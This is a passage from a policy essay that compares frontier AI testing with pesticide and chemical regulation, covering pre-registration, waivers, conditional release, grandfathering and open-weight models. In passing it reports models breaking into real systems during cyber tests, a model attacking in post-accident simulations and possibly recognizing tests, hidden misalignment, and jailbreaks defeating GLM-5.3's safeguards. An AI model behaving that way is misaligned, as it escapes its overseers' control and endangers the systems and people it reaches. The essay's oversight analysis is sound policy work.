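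Anthropic's account of the RNA task for Mythos 5.1 meets several of these requirements by reporting who the 57 human participants were, how long they had, and how many attempts the model made. Developers have more trouble with the sixth requirement, as Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2 suggests. Readers cannot know how much a test mattered if they cannot tell what score would have changed a decision.

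Some details, such as a question about making a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. It also would not have stopped the fraud at IBT, because a developer could fill in every item with invented numbers. To detect this, someone outside the company has to see the underlying records.

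### What outside evaluators can see

The nonprofit METR has reviewed more of this evidence than most outside groups. Its access has depended on its agreement with the company for each review. For a review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

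METR had narrower access before the release of Mythos 5 in June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through the kind of interface customers use, with a little extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

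METR's October 20 review examined Anthropic's written argument that its models were safe enough. Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report in August. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend.

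Anthropic based the rating on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely, and that the company had considered the right dangers. It also claimed that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it knew about, or from hidden misalignment that appeared only in certain situations. For hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior, it called prevention only "somewhat likely", so the argument there depends heavily on such misalignment being absent. The report includes an assessment of this reasoning by Claude, but that is not much of an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

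Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence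 suggested.

This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. An argument that a model is too weak to do great harm has to be made again for every stronger model, whereas a pesticide's toxicity stays the same from year to year. The argument is also hard to check, as METR found when it tried and failed to find an upper limit for Mythos 5. A member of the public who read only Anthropic's version would have overrated its monitoring.

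### More access and more redaction

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access much like employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them had received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before this arrangement and did not have such access.

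On November 5, METR published its first results under fuller access, which concerned a different risk, that AI would dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Findings like this make outside review worthwhile, because a developer has an interest in concluding that its model is just below the threshold.

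The public can check less of the evidence behind the companion study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

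Some secrecy is reasonable. American pesticide law protects manufacturing processes but generally lets the public obtain the safety studies. Safety evidence and commercial secrets are harder to separate in AI, because a measurement of how much a model speeds up research is both. A government inspector could see all of this evidence without publishing it, and would not need the company's permission to report a concern to a regulator.

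Before the new arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it worked in a research center that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges noted that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. He also objected that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

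METR's record is a partial answer to this. In May METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in response Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR criticized the company again in October, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The objection about authority is stronger. EPA can disregard data from a laboratory that turns inspectors away, but METR can only object, and it has to stay on good enough terms with Anthropic to be given access again.

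### Safeguards that AI could adopt now

Registering tests in advance requires little new science. Before testing a model for a release decision, a developer could file a list with a government institute. The list would include the model version, the tests, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the score that would lead to further testing. Hong and colleagues did much the same for their trial with novices. Registration matters more for automated tests than for rat studies, because a developer can repeat an automated test dozens of times in an afternoon and report the most favorable run.

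Developers also test models constantly during training, and a registry that included every informal check would be useless. But if the registry covered only official tests, a developer could label a test it was worried about "exploratory" and never report the result. An automatic log of all test runs would solve this problem. The developer would register only the tests it planned to rely on, and inspectors could check the others in the log.

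Keeping the transcripts would cost little. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them after models broke into real systems during cyber tests. If each took up 100 kilobytes, they would fill about 48 terabytes, which would cost roughly $1,000 a month to store at $20 a terabyte. The archive has already helped, since Anthropic found the fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic reported that the same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases and had connected them to the internet through a configuration error. As with IBT, a fault at one supplier affected many tests, though nobody has suggested fraud here.

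An archive is convincing only if the company cannot edit it without being detected. Laboratories use ink and signatures to guard against such edits. A developer could compute a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from each day's transcripts, and send it to the government institute. If anyone later changed a single letter of the transcripts, they would no longer match the hash. The institute would not have to see the transcripts unless it had a reason to.

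Inspectors could then check a random sample of the records. If 2 percent of a developer's test records were false, an inspector who examined 150 of them closely would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could also rerun some tests if the developer had kept the version of the model it tested. IBT's tests could not be repeated on the same rats, because the animals were dead. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but inspectors elsewhere would generally need new legal powers or the developer's consent.

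Checking whether a test was good enough is much harder. A pesticide inspector can compare the laboratory's work with its protocol, and EPA can compare the protocol with a published test method. For most AI tests, an inspector could only compare the work with the protocol. If a developer registered a budget of one million tokens and used one million, its records would match the protocol even if the model needed ten million to show what it could do.

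Shared tests and comparisons between companies depend on the same standards, which do not yet exist. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. A regulator could start with automated tests, for which it could fix the questions, the computing budget and the grading. Expert red-teaming would be much harder to standardize because experts can disagree, as the three chemistry experts did about whether Mythos 5.1 had helped them at all.

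## How regulators decide when data are missing

Chemical regulators often have to decide before they have all the data. They may have data on rats but not on people, or a study of bees may take another three years. They have four main ways to proceed: add a safety margin, allow sales while the company finishes its tests, rely on data about a similar substance, or waive the test. AI developers already do something like each of these, mostly on their own authority.

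### Safety factors

Suppose the most sensitive long-term study of a pesticide finds no harm in rats at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Nobody will repeat the experiment on people, so regulators divide that dose by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, which gives 5, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.5. For residues in food, a 1996 law requires EPA to divide by another 10 to protect infants and children, and EPA may use a smaller factor only if reliable data show that it would be safe. With the full factor, the acceptable dose is 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 0.75 milligrams a day for a 15-kilogram child.

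The first two factors date from the 1950s, when FDA scientists proposed a hundredfold margin as a rule of thumb. The combined margin is large enough for a greater share of chemicals than each factor is for its own difference, because few chemicals have both differences at their largest. If each factor of ten is enough for 95 percent of chemicals, and the two differences are unrelated and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, centered on no difference, then dividing by 100 is enough for about 99 percent.

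The children's factor also gives companies a reason to supply missing data. If a company has not tested its pesticide for harm to the developing brain, EPA can keep the full factor of ten. If the company runs the study and finds nothing worse than was already known, the acceptable dose may rise from 0.05 to 0.5, which could leave room for more crops on the label. This incentive depends on EPA keeping the full factor until the study is done, and campaign groups complain that EPA often reduces or drops it.

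### Safeguards applied as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called the ASL-3 Standard, although it had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. The company's policy at the time required these safeguards for any model that crossed certain capability thresholds, or that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below them. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the safeguards, but Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests, and Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for them.

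Some of the safeguards were filters that scanned questions and answers and blocked a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the filters, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Its August 2026 warning about Astra's cyber abilities also began with a danger it could not rule out.

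These decisions resemble safety factors because doubt led to more protection. But while EPA can respond to doubt by cutting the permitted dose to a tenth, a developer cannot similarly cut a model's usefulness to a weapon builder. A single trick that reliably defeats the filters could also remove most of the protection at once.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closest to a numerical factor. It aimed to design tests that would give warning about a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) before a model became dangerous. But nobody knew how much dangerous ability a sixfold increase would add.

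A few safeguards do have a numerical scale. One ASL-3 measure limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them at 10 megabytes a second, and more than 11 days at a tenth of that speed. A developer unsure how quickly it would notice a theft could reasonably add a safety factor to that limit.

Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, much as EPA can drop the children's factor. But Anthropic probably had less reason to settle the question than a pesticide company does, because the filters added only moderate computing costs and it wanted to practice using them before they became necessary. Even with the safeguards in place, it still had to test the model to rule out a need for the next level of protection.

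### Selling first and testing later

EPA can sometimes register a pesticide before the company has supplied all the required data. According to EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration*, Congress created this power in 1978 to fix an unfair result of its 1972 reforms. Data requirements had grown, so EPA had to refuse a new product that lacked the latest studies even if an identical older product with the same gaps was already on sale.

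Conditional registration also covers new uses and new active ingredients. For a new ingredient, EPA must find that the company has not had enough time to produce the data, that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm, and that the use is in the public interest. Companies typically get one to four years to finish the studies, and EPA can cancel the registration if they miss the deadline.

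GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) found that EPA did not know how well conditional registration was working. EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations as conditional, but that number was too high because the software did not let staff change a product's status after the company had met its conditions. Staff had also used the term for other approvals, such as those that depended on a change to the label. EPA's 20 product managers were each responsible for about 800 registrations, which they tracked with spreadsheets, handwritten notes and memory. In 1986, GAO had pointed out that EPA lacked a tracking system, and EPA had answered that it was developing one.

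As a result, EPA lost track of studies. The maker of the insecticide acetamiprid submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before EPA registered the product, but EPA discovered in 2012 that nobody had reviewed the study. Also in 2012, EPA found that two plant studies of the weedkiller foramsulfuron, due in 2004, had never arrived. Yet EPA's *Status of Conditional Registrations* (2022) lists plant studies of foramsulfuron that arrived in 2000 and 2001. Those studies may have been for a different product, or EPA may have had suitable data all along.

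In defense of its record, EPA examined 544 fairly recent conditional registrations and concluded that companies had completed 96 percent of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify the figure, partly because EPA could not find some of the documents. EPA's *Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration Web Page Now Available* (2014) reported that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data. Officials also told GAO that they could not recall a case in which the late data had led them to cancel a product. The original decisions may have been sound, or EPA may find it hard to withdraw a product that farmers already rely on.

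EPA conditionally registered a product made with tiny particles of silver in December 2011 and eventually listed 40 data requirements for it. By September 2022, more than ten years after registration, the company had satisfied nine, EPA had dropped ten, and 21 were still open. Seven of those were on hold until the company finished earlier tests, so tiering added to the delay. In 2017 a federal court struck down the conditional registration of another silver product because EPA had not shown that the registration was in the public interest.

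### The clothianidin field study

The best-documented dispute is over clothianidin, the neonicotinoid that later harmed wild bees in the Swedish trial. Rexrode, Barrett and colleagues (2003), in *EFED Risk Assessment for the Seed Treatment of Clothianidin 600FS*, reported that a swallowed dose of 0.0037 micrograms killed half of the honeybees in a test. One field study had found no effect on deaths, foraging for pollen or honey yield, but these EPA scientists worried that the chemical might build up in stored pollen and honey and harm larvae or the queen. They asked for a field test that would follow worker bees through a complete life cycle, about 63 days, and examine the queen.

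They had also proposed a warning about bee larvae on the label. In April 2003 they suggested that EPA register the product on condition that the company run the study, and delay the warning until they had reviewed the results, according to Beyond Pesticides and Pesticide Action Network North America's *Chronology of a core required study for clothianidin 2003-2010*. This was the reverse of a safety factor, because missing data led to less protection in the meantime.

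EPA's *Notice of Pesticide Registration* (2003) required the company to submit the field test and six other sets of data by May 30, 2006, the day the registration would end unless EPA renewed it. This design was sensible because a delay would have cost the company its sales if EPA had let the registration lapse.

EPA received the study in August 2006, about two months after the deadline, and accepted it in November 2007. EPA's *Data Evaluation Record* (2007) concluded that bees would encounter clothianidin on treated canola, but at levels too low to harm them.

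Three years later, EPA reclassified the study. DeCant (2010), in *Reclassification of MRID 46907801/46907802 Data Package 336888 for Clothianidin*, explained that the treated and untreated plots were one hectare each and could be as little as 250 meters apart, although bees may forage up to six kilometers from the hive. A circle of that radius covers about 11,300 hectares, so bees from either group could easily have fed on the other group's plot or on other plants. Two of 23 backup nectar samples from the untreated group contained clothianidin. If both groups are exposed to the pesticide, a study is less likely to find a difference between them.

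DeCant and Barrett (2010) concluded in *Clothianidin Registration of Prosper T400 Seed Treatment on Mustard Seed* that EPA still needed another field study, and they wanted to review its design before the work began. By then, clothianidin labels also allowed uses on turf, tobacco, apples and pears at up to 0.4 pounds per acre, whereas the 2003 assessment had assumed a maximum of 0.1 pounds.

The two campaign groups argued that EPA had no legal authority to allow use without the required study. They did not claim that clothianidin had caused the collapse of honeybee colonies. Researchers ran a larger field study in Ontario in 2012 and 2013, about ten years after the first registration. EPA's 2022 table nevertheless marks the 2003 condition as satisfied and cites the study its scientists had downgraded.

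### Releasing a model before the evaluations are finished

Besides a safety factor, Claude Opus 4 had something like a conditional registration, because Anthropic was still evaluating the model's dangerous abilities when customers began to use it. The main difference is that no outside body had set a deadline for the evaluation or could cancel the release if Anthropic never finished. The EU's Code of Practice has a more formal version for paperwork, which lets a developer acting in good faith send the AI Office its full report on a model up to 15 business days after release if it supplies an interim report immediately.

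A condition with a three-year deadline would do little for a frontier model. If a developer releases a new model every few months, customers will have moved on before the results arrive, and the developer will have little to lose if the regulator cancels the old model's approval. A regulator could instead bar the developer from releasing a successor until it had finished the required tests on the current model. The developer would then want the results quickly, as a pesticide company does before its first sale.

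Conditional release also assumes that somebody can end the release. A regulator can stop new sales of clothianidin, but the chemical stays in soil for months or years after farmers stop using it. Developers can shut off a model much faster if it runs on their own servers. They can't recall an open-weight model, so the tests for such a model have to come before release.

### Data from a similar product

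Under REACH, a company can sometimes predict a substance's toxicity from tests on a closely related one, a method called read-across. Suppose a company makes a solvent whose molecules have a chain of eight carbon atoms, and the solvents with seven and nine have similar, mild effects in 90-day studies. The company can argue that its solvent's effects will fall between theirs. It has to document why the substances should behave alike, and the data from the related solvents have to cover the same effects, over a comparable period, as the missing test. Read-across saves a lot of money and spares many animals from testing.

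Predicting a chemical's hazards from data on a similar one can go badly wrong. Hexane, a common industrial solvent, damages the nerves of workers who breathe too much of it, because the body converts it into a toxic compound. Heptane has one more carbon atom and seems to do far less of this damage. A company that relied on heptane data to predict the effects of hexane would miss hexane's most important hazard. Companies therefore need evidence about what the body does with both substances, as well as a comparison of their structures.

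ECHA and German authorities have repeatedly found that many companies left required data out of their REACH dossiers, and poorly justified read-across is a common fault. ECHA closely examines only a share of dossiers and picks many because they seem weak, so the failure rate among those it examines does not apply to all dossiers. But a company can sell its substance before ECHA examines the dossier closely, and ECHA may never do so.

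When Rexrode and colleagues assessed clothianidin for EPA, they also reasoned from a similar chemical, but to demand a new study rather than to skip one. They cited French beekeepers' reports of disoriented bees and failing hives after farmers planted sunflower seed treated with imidacloprid, a related insecticide. A loose resemblance is enough to justify requiring a test, because a mistake leads only to one unnecessary test, but a company that wants to skip a test should have to show a much closer match.

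The EU Code of Practice has a version of read-across for "similarly safe or safer" models. For a given risk, a developer can compare a new model with a reference model that has generally been through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin, on quick tests relevant to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, behavior or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. If both conditions hold, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

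Requiring a fully assessed reference model is a good rule because it limits chains of comparisons. If a developer could compare each new model with just the previous one, ten two-point increases might each pass as negligible, and the tenth model would score 20 points higher than the one outsiders had examined.

Similarity is harder to establish for models than for molecules. A chemist can draw both solvents and point to the extra carbon atom, but nobody can yet tell how two models' behavior will differ by comparing their billions of parameters. Small changes in training can have large effects. In 2025 researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. In the simulations that followed the accident at AISI, Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5 had.

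That change was an improvement, but a developer could just as easily miss a change for the worse, especially if its quick tests measured only ability. The Code's approach is therefore more convincing for dangerous knowledge, which a short test can measure fairly well, than for a model's tendency to break rules. To check for that tendency, a developer should repeat the behavioral tests on every new version.

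### Waivers

A waiver excuses a company from a test. EPA's 2022 table lists dozens of waivers for new ingredients. In 2002, the maker of the fungicide fluazinam asked to skip a 28-day study of rats breathing the chemical. EPA agreed because the label would require workers to wear respirators. The company submitted the full study in 2011, while EPA was reviewing the product again.

EPA also denies some waiver requests, but the data can still arrive years late. A similar breathing study of the fungicide boscalid was due in August 2004. EPA denied a waiver in March 2013 and received an acceptable study in January 2018.

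Anthropic sometimes skips its most expensive tests for models that do not advance the frontier. This is a kind of waiver, and often a reasonable one, but Anthropic makes the decision itself, whereas a pesticide company has to ask EPA, which can refuse. A regulator could require AI developers to apply for such waivers and could tie each one to a specific limit on use, as with fluazinam's respirators. For example, a developer might skip a laboratory trial for a model that only its own staff can use, but the waiver would end if the company offered the model to customers.

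### Testing the ingredient and selling the product

Sometimes a company runs every required study and an important gap remains because the studies tested something different from what people use. Most ecological tests, such as the basic ones on fish, use the active ingredient, though EPA also considers data on the finished product if available. Companies test finished products for short-term effects, such as poisoning and skin irritation, but the long-term animal studies mostly use the active ingredient alone.

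Testing the ingredient is more practical than testing every product that contains it. If 50 products contain the same weedkiller, one lifetime rat study of the ingredient might cost $2 million, and repeating the study for every product would cost $100 million. The product results would also be harder to interpret, since companies change their formulas and some of the other ingredients break down or wash away at different speeds.

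But the other ingredients can matter a great deal. Some older glyphosate products contained polyethoxylated tallow amine, a soap-like chemical that helped the weedkiller stick to leaves and was considerably more toxic to fish than glyphosate. The EU banned it from glyphosate products in 2016. Other additives are nearly harmless alone but make the active ingredient stronger. Piperonyl butoxide, for instance, kills few insects by itself, but it stops them from breaking down certain insecticides. Regulators would learn little about the mixture from a long-term test of either the additive or the insecticide alone.

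A released model also differs from the version in the laboratory, in ways that can make it safer or more dangerous. Safeguards make it safer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that developers rarely tested models both with and without them. Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although customers could easily remove the safeguards by training the model further. Anthropic had tested a version that seldom refused requests but had not reported how well the finished product resisted misuse. OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Meta had described some tests as running "without guardrails", but the model still refused some requests.

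Testing a model without safeguards shows roughly what a thief or a skilled attacker could get from it, while testing it with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could get. A model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them may be suitable for sale through the developer's own servers but not for release as open weights. Bowen and colleagues point out that this conclusion requires both tests.

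Tools can make a product more dangerous than the model that was tested. A web browser has no dangerous ability of its own, but it can make a model more capable, much as piperonyl butoxide makes an insecticide more potent. A model that can only write text might describe a computer attack mostly correctly but have no way to detect that one command is wrong. With a browser and a place to run code, it can look up the error and keep trying until the attack works.

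Teams of agents (copies of a model that work on a task with little supervision) widen the gap further. If one agent finds a working attack in 5 percent of its attempts, five test runs have a 77 percent chance of finding none. If a customer runs 50 agents, each able to check whether its attack works, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent. That chance would be lower if the agents tended to make the same mistakes, but it could still be far higher than the test suggested.

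A developer cannot test every combination of tools, further training and team size, since even four sets of tools, three trained versions and five team sizes make 60 products. It could instead follow the approach in EPA's rule for short-term tests on fish, which requires a test of the finished product if another ingredient is likely to make the pesticide more toxic. The developer could run its main evaluations with the most powerful tools and the largest team of agents it plans to offer, and repeat the relevant ones before adding a tool that might raise the risk.

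Customers also connect models to their own tools, which the developer may never see. The developer could test with the best publicly available tools and limit how many agents one customer can run. Neither measure would cover an open-weight model for long, since people can keep adding better tools to it for years after the last test.

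## Products already on the market when the rules arrive

When lawmakers pass a new safety law, they often exempt products already on sale from the tests that new products must pass, a practice known as grandfathering. They do this partly because a regulator cannot examine every existing product in its first year, and partly because companies have already built factories to make them. But people are usually exposed to the exempt products far more than to the new ones, and a temporary exemption can last for decades.

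### The American inventory

When EPA began reviewing new chemicals under TSCA in 1979, it also drew up an inventory of the about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce. A company could keep selling a listed chemical without testing it, and EPA had to justify any test it wanted to require.

Over the next four decades, EPA required tests on about 200 of these chemicals, or 0.3 percent. It used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five chemicals or chemical groups. One was PCBs, which Congress had singled out in the law. Another was asbestos. EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991.

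The figure of 62,000 overstates the problem, because companies made many of the listed chemicals in tiny amounts or had stopped making them. But toxicity data were also lacking for the chemicals that mattered most. In 1998 EPA looked at about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in quantities of more than a million pounds a year. It found no basic toxicity data for 43 percent of them and a full basic set for only 7 percent. A full set cost about $200,000 per chemical, so filling every gap would have cost at most about $520 million. EPA wrote to the heads of more than 900 companies and asked them to volunteer to sponsor chemicals by supplying the missing data. A 2004 review found 156 chemicals that probably still needed a sponsor.

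The 2016 amendments required EPA to work through existing chemicals in order of priority and by set deadlines. Prero, Culleen and colleagues, in *Pesticides and Chemicals*, count 38 chemicals at some stage of this process by the end of 2025 and report that EPA was behind schedule. In 2024 EPA issued final rules for five of the first ten chemicals, including one form of asbestos. All five rules faced court challenges in 2025, and EPA was reconsidering at least three of them. EPA issued no new test orders in 2025, although it had projected about 14 a year.

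EPA started full evaluations of 38 chemicals in nine and a half years, an average of four a year. In 2019 it found that about 40,000 of the chemicals on its inventory were still in commercial use. If only 1 percent of those needed a full evaluation, EPA would take a century to start them all at that rate. EPA gives new chemicals much closer attention. In fiscal year 2025, it imposed some form of regulation in 84 percent of its decisions on them.

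### How Europe ended its exemption

In September 1981, Europe began requiring companies to notify authorities of new substances and test them, but it exempted about 100,000 substances already on the market. Under a 1993 law, officials chose 141 of these for risk assessment. A 1999 study of the substances that European companies made in the largest volumes found that the EU's database had a full set of basic data for only 14 percent and no data for 21 percent.

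REACH, which took effect in 2007, gave companies deadlines for registering the old substances:

| Deadline | Existing substances due |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more a year; 100 tonnes or more if very toxic to aquatic life; 1 tonne or more if known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm |
| May 31, 2013 | 100 tonnes or more |
| May 31, 2018 | 1 tonne or more |

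Companies therefore had to register a carcinogen made at two tonnes a year by the same date as a mild solvent made at 50,000 tonnes. By the last deadline, they had registered about 21,500 substances. They no longer made many of the others, or made less than a tonne of each a year.

REACH moved faster than TSCA mainly because a company that missed the registration deadline lost the right to sell its substance. ECHA did not have to choose substances one by one or prove anything about them. Under TSCA, EPA has to pick a chemical and open a proceeding, and the company can keep selling while the proceeding drags on. However, many companies met the REACH deadline with incomplete dossiers. REACH also kept part of the exemption for old substances. In the lowest tonnage band, a company could register one with data on its physical properties alone, unless there were signs that it was hazardous.

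### Gatekeepers and exorcists

In 1983 Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, described two kinds of risk regulator. Gatekeepers screen new products before sale, and the company has to satisfy them. Exorcists try to remove established hazards, and they have to make the case for removal themselves. Huber argued that this double standard can make people less safe. New products often replace older, more dangerous ones, so a strict gatekeeper who delays a new product prolongs the use of the old one.

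Suppose an old solvent causes ten illnesses a year in an industry, and a company develops a replacement. There is a 90 percent chance that the replacement would cause four illnesses a year and a 10 percent chance that it would cause 30. The expected number of illnesses over ten years depends on what the regulator does:

| Policy | Expected illnesses over ten years |
|---|---|
| Keep the old solvent | 100 |
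| Switch at once, without tests | 66 |
| Switch after three years of tests, if the replacement passes | about 62 |
| Switch after four years of tests, if the replacement passes | about 68 |

Even if the tests never make a mistake, three years of testing is only slightly better than none, and four years is slightly worse. If the company gives up because of the cost of testing, the industry is back to 100. A regulator who sees only the replacement's dossier cannot make this comparison, because nobody has been required to count the illnesses from the old solvent.

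Delays of this length do happen. According to Prero and colleagues, EPA's reviews of new chemicals have taken several years on average. They see a promising sign in 18 chemicals that EPA both received and decided in fiscal year 2025, in less than six months on average. But this group could not include any review that took more than a year, and the slow cases submitted that year are still pending.

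In 2001, the European Commission made a similar complaint about its own system, arguing that the exemption encouraged companies to keep using untested substances and discouraged research into new ones. The argument better supports testing both old and new products, which is roughly what REACH did. It does not show that regulators should stop screening new products, because the untested replacement in the example has a 10 percent chance of causing three times as many illnesses as the old solvent.

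### Whether older AI models are safer

Huber's argument depends on new products being safer than the ones they replace. But a new frontier AI model can generally do more than its predecessor, including more harm, so a developer that keeps selling last year's model adds little to the danger. An exemption for old models therefore seems less risky than an exemption for old chemicals.

But behavior can improve from one model to the next, and then the argument applies to AI as well. In the simulations that followed the accident at AISI, Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Suppose the newer model does behave better and was not just recognizing the test. If a law required three months of review for Mythos 5.1 but exempted Mythos 5, customers would spend those months using the model that behaved worse.

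An old model's abilities can also grow after its release. DeepSeek's experiments showed that a model can score higher if it uses more computation on each question, and that training it on the answers of a stronger model, such as R1, can improve it a great deal. Good evidence that a model was harmless in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that it will be harmless in 2027, when it might have better tools and a stronger model's answers to learn from. Chemicals have a milder version of this problem, since a new additive can make an old active ingredient more potent.

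A developer can restrict or shut down an old model that runs on its own servers, but not copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

### Open-weight models and recall

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. About five months later, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities from the Chinese company Z.ai, was available to anyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues published the study for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have also found the model capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 built working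 attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

That study also shows that an unchanged model can remain dangerous for years, because every newly published fix gives attackers another chance.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. If a law covering only models released from then on took effect on January 1, 2028, and the gap stayed the same, the open-weight models already in circulation would match the best closed models of about June 2027. The law could not take that level of hacking ability away from anyone. If lawmakers postponed the law by a year, the level it could not remove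 would rise to that of the best closed models of about June 2028.

The same gap limits what a rule on closed models can achieve if open-weight developers are exempt or ignore it. Keeping a dangerous closed model off the market would then delay public access to something similar by six or seven months, until people could download an open-weight equivalent. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took nearly eight months from its first session to publication, so a regulator that waited for such a trial could get the results after that equivalent had appeared.

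Six months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the organizations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Regulators can also use a worrying test result for a closed model to anticipate what open-weight models may soon be able to do.

The gap may be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for an earlier group of open-weight models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. These estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that developers have released, so the gap to the strongest internal models is larger. They also cover only cyber abilities, and the evidence on biology is thinner. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that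 the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind in both cyber and biology, and that the model refused none of the dangerous tasks it was given.

A regulator could order Z.ai to take GLM-5.3 off its website, but the order would not affect copies already downloaded. The regulator would have more influence over companies that run the model for others. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that businesses should have to check that any frontier model they use is on a national register. Such a rule, if applied to older open-weight models, could keep cloud companies from offering a dangerous one, but it would do little to stop a criminal group from running the model on its own computers.

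McKernon and colleagues would set the registration threshold above the models already deployed when they published the proposal. This keeps the burden low, but it is weaker in one respect than the TSCA inventory, which at least recorded what was on the market. A government could exempt older models from testing and still require developers to register them, which would take a few hours of paperwork.

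### The European deadline for older models

The EU AI Act gives older general-purpose models a deadline instead of a permanent exemption. Its duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed several other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this deadline, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

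Two years is short for a chemical, but it may be most of a model's commercial life. Many models released before August 2025 will have few users left by the deadline. Some of the duties are also lighter for these older models. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, developers do not have to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn data, if this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and their summary of the training data.

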